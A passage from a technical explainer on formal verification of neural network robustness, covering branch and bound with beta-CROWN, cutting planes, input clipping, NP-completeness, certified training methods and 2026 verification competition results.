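Three neurons have eight on/off patterns, but this proof needed only two cases. Splitting on either of the other neurons would not have helped. For example, the cases x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 both contain the origin, where the relaxed third neuron can still output 0.5 instead of 0. Neither case can therefore have a bound above −0.5.

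### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also cut the input region, usually by halving a box along one coordinate. In the small network, splitting the third neuron also does this, because its pre-activation is x₁. On the half with x₁ in [0, 1], the first two pre-activations range over [−1, 2], so CROWN's usual rule sets both slopes to 1. On the other half they range over [−2, 1], and the rule sets both slopes to 0. Plain CROWN therefore proves the property after one cut, without optimising the slopes. A cut on x₂ would not help, because the origin lies in both halves and the third neuron stays unstable.

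The number of cuts a proof needs depends on the bounding method. Where x₁ > |x₂|, the IBP bound on a small square of side w is 0.5 − 3w, so IBP needs squares less than 1/6 wide there.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses networks with five inputs, and halving each input's range a few times narrows the range of every neuron. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving each pixel's range just once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. For images, verifiers therefore usually split neurons, which lets them concentrate on the few that loosen the bound most.

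Some regions need a different kind of split. If an attacker may change any five pixels of an MNIST image by any amount, the region is not a box, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of five pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) branches on which pixels may change. It starts with no pixel fixed and tries to bound the combined effect of the worst five changes. If that fails, it can create one case for each pixel that might be among the five, then fix a second pixel in the undecided cases, and so on. It can also group many sets of pixels into a single case. At five pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier verifier.

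### The multiplier β

After a neuron split, the verifier should minimise each case's linear bound over only the inputs in that case. This made no difference in the proof above because both bounds were constants, but it usually matters, and CROWN on its own cannot use a condition such as z ≥ 0.

For a single neuron ReLU(x₁) with x₁ in [−1, 1], the active case replaces the neuron with x₁, whose minimum over the whole box is −1. This is a poor bound because ReLU is never negative. Adding the term −βx₁ with β = 1 gives x₁ − x₁ = 0 everywhere, which restores the correct bound of 0.

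The same step works for any split. Let g be a lower bound on f in the case z ≥ 0, and let β be any number that is at least 0. For every input in the case, βz is at least 0, so subtracting it cannot raise the value:

f(x) ≥ g(x) ≥ g(x) − βz(x) ≥ the minimum of g − βz over the whole region

The last minimum doesn't include the split as a constraint, so ordinary bound propagation can bound it. β is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that replaces a constraint with a penalty for breaking it. Inputs that break the constraint z ≥ 0 have a negative z, so −βz raises their value and makes them less likely to determine the minimum. For the case z ≤ 0, the term is +βz instead.

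The active case of the first neuron, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, shows why the penalty matters. The linear bound is

f(x) ≥ α₂x₁ + (1 − α₂)x₂ − 0.5

and its minimum over the square is −1.5 for every slope α₂, which is worse than the −0.5 available before the split. Shrinking the box would not help, because each coordinate can still take any value from −1 to 1 within this case. But subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) with α₂ = β = 0.5 cancels both variables and brings the bound back to −0.5.

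Wang and colleagues added this term to CROWN to make β-CROWN. When the backward pass reaches a split neuron with z ≥ 0, it subtracts β from the coefficient of z and continues towards the input as before. The verifier raises the bound by adjusting every β together with the slopes, and the bound is sound for any non-negative values of β. The optimised bounds are still equivalent to the triangle linear program when the split constraints are included.

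The multipliers also help the verifier detect empty cases, which contain no inputs. Suppose two neurons have pre-activations x₁ and x₁ + 0.5, and a case makes the first active and the second inactive. No input satisfies both x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 0. If both multipliers equal β, the added terms are −βx₁ + β(x₁ + 0.5) = 0.5β, which grows without limit as β increases. Once the bound passes 0, the verifier discards the case. CROWN without β cannot detect such contradictions and may keep splitting empty cases.

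### The α,β-CROWN loop

α,β-CROWN combines these parts with an attack. For an image classifier, a typical run has six steps:

1. Attack the network. If the attack finds a counterexample, report "falsified".
2. Bound the whole region with α-CROWN. If the bound is above 0, report "verified". Otherwise put the region in a pool of undecided subproblems.
3. Take a batch of subproblems from the pool, choose an unstable neuron in each, and split it into its two cases.
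4. Bound all the new subproblems together on a GPU, optimising the slopes and multipliers for a few steps.
5. Discard every subproblem with a bound above 0 and return the rest to the pool.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the pool is empty ("verified"), a counterexample appears ("falsified"), or time or memory runs out ("unknown").

The bounding step can also produce counterexamples. For each subproblem, the verifier finds the input that minimises the linear bound and runs the network on it. If the margin at that input is zero or less, the input is a counterexample to the property.

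Batching makes the loop fast. Wang and colleagues split up to 4,096 subproblems at a time on small networks, but only eight on a network with skip connections. Recomputing the bounds of every hidden layer after each split took too long, so they computed them once at the start and afterwards updated only the neurons they had split. This made the bounds looser but let the verifier examine many more subproblems, which worked better overall for most of their networks.

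Step 3 needs a rule for choosing which neuron to split. A widely used rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the largest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses those estimates to shortlist neurons, then bounds both cases of each candidate before choosing. In the small network, trial splits would give a bound of 0.5 for the third neuron and at most −0.5 for the others, so FSB would correctly choose the third.

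### What the first experiments showed

In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three small CIFAR-10 networks (Base, Wide and Deep), using 100 properties for each network and a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the average time and the share of properties that timed out.

| Bounding method and branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
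| GPU bound propagation without β (*Fast and Complete*) | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

The first two rows come from the papers that introduced those methods, so differences in hardware explain part of the gap. But on Base, the linear programming method examined about 1,000 branches per property on average, or one every 2.3 seconds, while β-CROWN with the same branching rule examined about 510,000, or more than 2,000 a second. Switching β-CROWN to FSB, a different rule for choosing which neuron to split, cut the number of branches to about 208,000 and halved the time.

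Branch and bound also overcomes the convex relaxation barrier. Each subproblem still relaxes each neuron separately, but the splits remove the relaxation where it loosens the bound most. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, CROWN alone certified 1.0% of 200 images. A leading multi-neuron relaxation certified 44.5%, and β-CROWN certified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds per image. For 23.5% of the images, the network had erred or attacks had found counterexamples, so no sound verifier could have certified more than 76.5%.

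On a larger CIFAR-10 network, also trained on adversarial examples, β-CROWN certified 46.5% against an upper limit of 65%. Later work has tried to close such gaps by choosing better splits and making each split more effective.

### Looking further ahead

FSB scores a split by its immediate effect, but a split with a small immediate effect may make the next one much more useful. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate two levels of splitting before choosing. Because this takes time, they do it only near the top of the search tree, where a poor choice affects everything below. In α,β-CROWN, they apply it to 15 candidate neurons in each of the first five rounds and then return to FSB.

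The score rewards balance between the two cases, because a split that makes one case easy and leaves the other almost as hard as before is less useful than one that simplifies both. If the simulated second splits score S⁺ in one case and S⁻ in the other, the candidate split gets a bonus proportional to S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1). Scores of 5 and 5 give about 2.3, while 9 and 1 give only 0.8.

On six image benchmarks, counting only proofs that needed branch and bound, lookahead made α,β-CROWN 15% to 24% faster on average. The verifier proved 413 properties instead of 411, so lookahead mostly saved time on problems it could already solve. The gains were larger but less consistent in Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors. The number of solved problems rose from 30 to 47 on one benchmark but fell slightly on some MNIST networks. Lookahead also slows down easy problems. One took 2.5 seconds instead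 of 0.2, while a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that tightens a relaxation without excluding any possible counterexample. For example, y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2y₃ is a cut that gives the small network its exact minimum without a split. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which gives each cut its own multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for each split. It can therefore use any linear inequality that relates the neurons, and it still runs on a GPU.

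GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a mixed integer programming solver, a general-purpose program for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here each unstable neuron has such a variable, s, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if inactive. These solvers produce strong cuts for small networks, but on large ones they may find none before time runs out.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, take cuts from the search itself. Suppose that the verifier has proved the property for the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so

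s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1

The inequality does exclude real inputs, but only ones for which the property is already proved. It can tighten bounds all over the search tree, including in branches that have not split either neuron. In general, if the proved case has a set A of active neurons and a set B of inactive ones, the cut is

(sum of s over A) − (sum of s over B) ≤ |A| − 1

where |A| is the number of neurons in A. The left side reaches |A| only when every neuron is in the state that the proved case specifies.

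Cuts with fewer neurons exclude more of the search space, so the method, BICCOS, tries to drop neurons from each cut. If assuming neuron 1 is inactive is enough to prove the property, the cut becomes s₁ ≥ 1, and the verifier can treat that neuron as active from then on. BICCOS also grows several shallow search trees before the main search, only to collect cuts.

### Clipping the input region

A linear bound that fails to prove a property for a whole region may still prove it for part of the region. In the small network, setting both slopes to 1 gave f(x) ≥ x₁ − 0.5, which is positive wherever x₁ > 0.5. Setting both to 0 gave f(x) ≥ −x₁ − 0.5, which is positive wherever x₁ < −0.5. Any counterexample must therefore have x₁ in [−0.5, 0.5], so the verifier can discard the rest of the square.

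On this narrower region, the upper line for the third neuron is (x₁ + 0.5)/2, and the same two choices of slope give f(x) ≥ x₁ and f(x) ≥ −x₁. These bounds leave only the line x₁ = 0 to check. On that line the third neuron outputs 0 and f is at least 0.5, so two rounds of clipping prove the property without a split.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) added two forms of clipping to α,β-CROWN. Both use linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed, either from the output bound, as above, or from neuron splits. One form, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. For example, if the box is [−1, 1]² and a case requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, neither coordinate can be below 0, because the other is at most 1, so the box shrinks to [0, 1]². The verifier then updates the hidden neurons' ranges by minimising their stored linear bounds over the smaller box, without a new backward pass.

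Complete clipping uses the inequality unchanged to tighten the bounds of selected hidden neurons directly. For a single inequality, it finds the best value of one multiplier. The bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of that multiplier, so its maximum lies at zero or at one of the corners, and sorting the corners locates it exactly. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A standard linear programming solver took more than 800 times as long to reach similar accuracy.

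Clipping helps most on problems with few inputs. On a benchmark of neural network controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each subproblem took longer. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping reduced the time to 1,166 seconds. The clearest gain came on a large stability problem for a simulated quadrotor, where α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping but finished in 29 hours with complete clipping, after 1.5 billion subproblems.

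For image classifiers, the table compares the share of properties proved with cuts, with clipping, and with both. The upper limit is the largest share that any sound verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | Solver's cuts (GCP-CROWN) | Inferred cuts (BICCOS) | Clipping with β-CROWN | Clipping with BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 71.0% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
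| CIFAR-10, larger network | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | – | 60.5% | 63.0% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | – | 69.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

The first two networks are the ones trained on adversarial examples in the 2021 experiments. On the MNIST network, inferred cuts closed almost the whole gap. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, four years of improvements added 4.5 points and left 13.5 points undecided. Some of the undecided properties may be false, with counterexamples that the attacks missed.

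### Activations other than ReLU

A verifier can also split the input range of a smooth activation, even though the function has no natural pair of linear cases. GenBaB, an extension of α,β-CROWN that Shi and colleagues published in 2025, splits a neuron's input z at a chosen point s into the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s and relaxes each one separately. It also handles operations with several inputs, such as multiplication.

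Splitting the range of z² tightens its upper bound but never makes it exact. On [−1, 1], the chord that bounds z² from above is the constant 1, which is too high by 1 at z = 0. After a split at 0, the chord on [0, 1] is z, and the largest error is 0.25, at z = 0.5. Each further halving of the range divides the largest error by four. The bounds on a ReLU, by contrast, become exact after one split at 0. The general method can prove many properties of smooth networks, but Wang and colleagues note that completeness is hard to guarantee for them.

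This extension lets α,β-CROWN handle vision transformers, image classifiers that use multiplication and softmax as well as ReLUs. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report that on one vision transformer benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 59% of the properties without clipping and 61% with clipping, which also halved the average time.

### What NP-completeness implies

*Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) proves that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even for simple properties. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed "yes" answer in polynomial time, where the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

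Checking a counterexample is easy, since it only requires running the network. To see why finding one can be hard, consider a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must hold. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies such a formula is a standard NP-complete problem, and a network with one hidden layer can encode it. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true, and let f be the sum of two kinds of term:

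- for each clause, a ReLU such as ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 if "a or b or not c" holds and 1 if it fails, when the inputs are all 0 or 1
- for each variable x, the term 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between

No term is negative, so f is 0 only where every term is 0, and those points are the assignments that satisfy the formula. The property "f(x) > 0 throughout the box" is therefore true exactly when the formula has no solution. A complete verifier that always finished in polynomial time could decide whether any such formula has a solution in polynomial time, and nobody knows how to do that.

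The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. Reluplex, the verifier in the same paper, proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which each have 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) attributes this to handling ReLUs lazily. Reluplex first solves the linear part of the problem, and the resulting bounds often show that a neuron has only one possible state. It splits a neuron only when it has to. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) showed that this procedure is a form of branch and bound.

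Having few inputs also limits the worst case. With two inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, each neuron switches along a line, and n lines divide a plane into at most n(n + 1)/2 + 1 pieces. For 300 neurons that is 45,151 pieces, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. The theorem also does not rule out fast incomplete verifiers. CROWN always runs in polynomial time, which is possible because it may answer "unknown".

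### When the method is complete

Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. If N neurons are unstable, the search has at most 2ᴺ final cases, in which every neuron has a fixed state. The network is linear in each final case, so no relaxation is needed, and the best multipliers give the exact minimum or show that no input in the region fits the case. The lowest of these minima is the true minimum over the region. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, enough time and memory, and an optimiser that runs to convergence in the final cases.

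That guarantee is impractical even for a modest N. At the 2021 rate of about 2,000 branches a second, checking the final cases for 40 unstable neurons would take more than 15 years, and image classifiers can have thousands of unstable neurons. Wang and colleagues observe that most runs either finish or time out long before splitting every unstable neuron. Successful runs finish because bounds rise above 0 after relatively few splits, so those cases need no further splitting.

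If a run times out, the lowest bound among the subproblems in the pool is still a certified lower bound on the margin. If that bound is −0.2, the margin is at least −0.2 everywhere in the region. This doesn't prove that the classifier is robust, but it would prove a weaker property that only requires a margin of at least −0.2.

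## Training networks that can be certified

Branch and bound takes the network as given. Certified training instead chooses the weights so that the finished network is easier to verify.

An ordinary network can be hard to certify even at inputs where it is robust, because nothing in its training keeps the computed bounds narrow. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear layers in their networks widened interval bounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Wide bounds make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron loosens the bounds further and gives branch and bound another neuron to split.

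Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs found by an attack, solves only part of this problem. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained a seven-layer MNIST classifier this way for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. It kept 98.97% accuracy under attack, but a complete verifier with 1,000 seconds per image certified none of the first ten images. The same architecture trained with interval bounds had a certified accuracy of 98.26%. To estimate how many neurons were unstable, they ran each network on 50 noisy copies of an image and counted the neurons that switched on or off. Adversarial training left far fewer unstable neurons than ordinary training. Training with interval bounds left fewer still, about a third as many as EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training.

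The three-neuron network shows how a change of weights can help. Multiply its output weights by a factor s between 0 and 1:

f(x) = s·[ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁)] + 0.5

The bracket is never negative and equals 0 at the origin, so the true minimum is 0.5 for every s. The IBP bound is 0.5 − 2s, which proves the property only if s is below 0.25. The best CROWN bound is 0.5 − s, which proves it only if s is below 0.5. Branch and bound proves it for any s. Shrinking s flattens the function without raising the minimum margin. For example, the margin at (0, 1) falls from 1.5 at s = 1 to 0.7 at s = 0.2. A weaker verifier therefore requires a flatter network, which has less freedom to fit the data.

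### The loss functions

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong the network's scores are. For two classes, the usual loss at an input with margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is small when m is large and positive. Robust training aims to reduce the worst-case loss, the highest loss anywhere in the input region. Computing the worst-case loss exactly is as hard as complete verification, so every method uses a substitute.

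Adversarial training uses L_adv, the loss at the input that an attack finds. IBP training uses L_IBP, the loss computed from interval lower bounds on the margins. The attack may miss the worst input, and the bounds may be too pessimistic, so

L_adv ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L_IBP

IBP training is unstable if it starts at the full radius, so programs raise ε gradually from 0.

CROWN-IBP training computes its margin bounds with a single CROWN pass over IBP ranges. Its original version uses these tighter bounds early in training and gradually replaces them with plain IBP bounds.

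More recent methods combine attacks with interval bounds. Müller and colleagues' SABR runs an attack, then propagates intervals for a small box of radius λε around the input it finds, moving the box if necessary to keep it inside the region. Setting λ = 0 gives adversarial training, and λ = 1 gives IBP training. In trained networks, a ReLU layer's inputs are more often negative than positive. Müller and colleagues proved that, under this condition, halving the width of the input intervals more than halves the average width of the output intervals, so a small box removes a disproportionate share of the error.

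MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP

Here α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with CROWN's slopes.

The table gives these losses for the original three-neuron network (s = 1) on the square, assuming that the attack returns the origin.

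| Training loss | Margin it uses | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| SABR, λ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 1.09 |
| IBP | −1.5 | 1.70 |

The true worst-case loss is 0.47, so any IBP loss above that comes from loose bounds. Training on the IBP loss would still adjust the weights to reduce this excess, making the network's output less sensitive to its input even though the network is already robust. Müller and colleagues call this effect over-regularisation and blame it for the low standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of IBP-trained networks.

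The losses of SABR and MTL-IBP can fall below the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that a network is robust. The certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the network after training.

The best mixture depends on the radius and the verifier. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, but around 0.5 at 8/255. At the smaller radius, branch and bound can make up for loose bounds. It certified 63.24% of test images on their MTL-IBP network, compared with 51.35% for fast incomplete methods. At the larger radius, branch and bound helps less, so training has to produce tighter bounds. Mao and colleagues similarly found, across six certified training methods, that the networks with the highest certified accuracy at small radii had quite loose interval bounds.

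### Why looser bounds can train better

Tighter bounds certify more images on a fixed network, but they can work worse than looser bounds in training. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, where they trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations at ε = 0.3.

| Relaxation used in training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8% |
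| hBox (intervals at unstable neurons, exact elsewhere) | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the switch to IBP | 75.4% |
| CROWN | 70.2% |
| DeepZ | 69.8% |

hBox did worse than IBP even though its bounds are provably tighter on every network. With the same weights, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, so the best weights for hBox must certify at least as many images as the best weights for IBP. Training must therefore have failed to find the best weights for hBox.

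Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss. The first is discontinuity. Under CROWN's usual rule, an unstable neuron's lower slope jumps from 0 to 1 as u passes −l. For example, if a neuron's input ranges over [−1, u] and u is 0.99, the lower line is 0 and the certified lower bound on the neuron's output is 0. When u is 1.01, the line is z and the bound drops to −1. A tiny change in the weights can cause this jump, and the gradient doesn't reflect it because it measures only the local slope of the loss. CROWN-IBP and hBox also have jumps.

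The second property is sensitivity. With some relaxations, the bounds depend on the weights in a complicated, nonlinear way, which makes gradient steps less reliable. DeepZ and IBP both have continuous losses, but DeepZ's is sensitive and IBP's is much less so. The explanation fits these results, but the problem is hard to fix because modifications that improved one property often harmed another.

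Approximating the worst-case loss more closely does not reliably help either. De Palma and colleagues estimated this loss on CIFAR-10 by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each rival class. The best network's training loss was above the estimate at ε = 2/255 and below it at ε = 8/255, and it was not necessarily the closest match in either case.

### Six networks trained in 2026

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, built from six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Three use CNN-7, a standard seven-layer convolutional network, and three use a version with twice as many filters in each convolutional layer. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Ladner and colleagues report results from running α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

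| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

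Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out. At 2/255, so many timed out that either network could be the more robust one. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the standard one's from 66.04% to 72.62%. At 8/255, a better verifier could raise the certified figures by less than 1.5 points.

The benchmark contains ten problems from each network: two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer, and three that timed out. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, argues that verification has become a major bottleneck, because better training is of limited use if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

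### Which method is best

Each training method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method can be misleading. Kaulen and colleagues compared the methods' Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the front if no other network is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. For each method and task, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings, using fast incomplete bounds to estimate certified accuracy. α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

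At small radii, SABR did best when standard accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP did best when certified accuracy mattered more. On TinyImageNet, one SABR network reached 42.10% standard and 27.42% certified accuracy, and one MTL-IBP network reached 39.75% and 30.67%. In a weighted average of the two accuracies, the SABR network scores higher only if standard accuracy has more than 58% of the weight. The choice matters less on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where a SABR network had 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy and an MTL-IBP network had 79.87% and 64.54%. The difference in certified accuracy is 0.43 points, which is smaller than the largest standard deviation between training seeds that Kaulen and colleagues measured, 0.5 points.

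At 8/255, all four methods produced networks on the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP did best towards the high-accuracy end and the two newer methods towards the high-certification end, but the differences were modest. Almost all the progress at this radius has been in standard accuracy, which rose from 48.94% in a leading 2021 IBP result to 57.19% for the CNN-7 in the 2026 benchmark. Certified accuracy rose only from 34.97% to 35.49% between the same two results.

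Some of the apparent progress at small radii came from poorly tuned baselines. Mao and colleagues had already tuned CROWN-IBP for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and reported 67.60% standard and 57.11% certified accuracy. The wider search found a CROWN-IBP network with 76.33% standard and 60.94% certified accuracy.

All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate validation images instead, the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 were worse for every method. They also found that a limit of 100 seconds per image identified nearly the same best CIFAR-10 settings as a limit of 1,000 seconds. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit cut verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify rather than raising time limits to certify a few more images.

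### A price of robustness or of provability

Certified networks are much less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones. This could be because any robust network has to ignore some details that help with classification, or because making a network easy to verify lowers its accuracy. Comparing certified networks with adversarially trained ones helps to separate these two causes. Mao and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 in both ways, and ordinary training of the same architecture gives 91.27% accuracy.

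| Radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

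At 2/255, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 2.6 points and MTL-IBP lowers it by 12.5, and the adversarially trained network also does better under attack. This suggests that about 10 of the 12.5 points are lost in making robustness provable. At 8/255, the two networks do equally well under attack, but MTL-IBP is 24 points less accurate on unaltered images.

However, accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so the adversarially trained networks may be less robust than they look. If they are, MTL-IBP did gain robustness in exchange for some of the extra accuracy it lost. The certified figure of "about 0%" doesn't show whether this happened, because it is based on ten images that the verifier failed to decide in time. In the small MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues checked completely, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 0.3 to 10 points. An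 error of 10 points at 2/255 would make the two CIFAR-10 networks about equally robust, but the adversarially trained one would still be 10 points more accurate on unaltered images.

Robustness itself seems to reduce standard accuracy, since adversarial training, which involves no certified bounds, lowers it by 12.6 points at 8/255. Certified training can also make a network more robust as well as easier to verify. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the IBP-trained network kept 94.30% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the PGD-trained network's 93.83%. Its certified accuracy was 93.80%, so nearly all of its accuracy under attack is proved.

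The evidence therefore suggests that requiring robustness and requiring provability both reduce accuracy, with provability accounting for most of the loss on CIFAR-10. The loss from provability is not mathematically necessary, because ReLU networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function. It also varies with the architecture. SortNet, a network designed to resist ℓ∞ changes, reached 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 5 points more certified accuracy than the best ReLU networks at a similar standard accuracy. At 2/255, however, its 67.72% standard and 56.94% certified accuracy are well below the figures for MTL-IBP.

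## How far verification scales with network size and architecture

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but only 123 of 200 properties of two classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons are unstable, how loose their relaxations are and how many layers the looseness passes through.

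### What makes a network hard to verify

Relusplitter, a benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' competition report, isolates the effect of unstable neurons by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the network's function. Suppose a neuron's input z ranges over [0, 2], so the neuron is stable and outputs z. The expression ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1 also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. If CROWN relaxes each ReLU with a slope of 0.5, its lower bound drops from exactly z to z − 0.5. α,β-CROWN proved all 96 true properties in this benchmark, which mixes original and altered networks. SuperSimple, a minimal verifier that attacks the network and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, proved 28.

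A larger region makes more neurons unstable and widens the range of each one, so the certified share can fall steeply as the radius grows, as it did in Le and Cao's MNIST experiment. A very small region can make a large network easy to verify. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark has networks with up to 7.4 million parameters that classify objects seen by a moving camera. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of its 100 problems, in which the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees.

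Having few inputs helps because the verifier can cut the input region into small pieces. One benchmark uses networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, and five tools solved all 32 of its problems. But even a small network with few inputs can be hard to verify. Another benchmark tests the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor, using a network with six inputs and 275 parameters. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, proved any of the benchmark's 68 true properties, which cover whole rings of states around the controller's target instead of a small ball around one input.

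Relaxations get looser with depth, because each layer's relaxation starts from the ranges computed for earlier layers. The type of nonlinearity also matters. The relaxation error of a ReLU shrinks as its input range narrows, and it disappears after one split. Binarised networks use the sign function, which outputs −1 or 1. If the input range includes zero, the relaxation must allow both outputs, however narrow the range. On a benchmark of binarised traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any of the 45 properties. This is limited evidence that binarised networks are hard to verify, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the properties, so at most nine could have been proved.

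Memory directly limits the size of network that can be verified. When CROWN bounds the neurons of one layer in terms of those in an earlier layer, it needs a coefficient for every pair. Two layers of 10,000 neurons need 100 million coefficients, or 400 MB at four bytes each. Two layers of 100,000 need 40 GB, more than the largest GPU available in the competition could hold. A verifier can process the neurons in batches, but that takes longer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies GPU memory as the practical limit on bound propagation, since standard implementations keep the weights and coefficients on one GPU. The paper adapts two techniques for training large models to auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN, dividing the work and the stored numbers among several GPUs.

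### Why the parameter count misleads

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven competition benchmarks, ordered by the size of each benchmark's largest network. Deciding a problem means proving the property or finding a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
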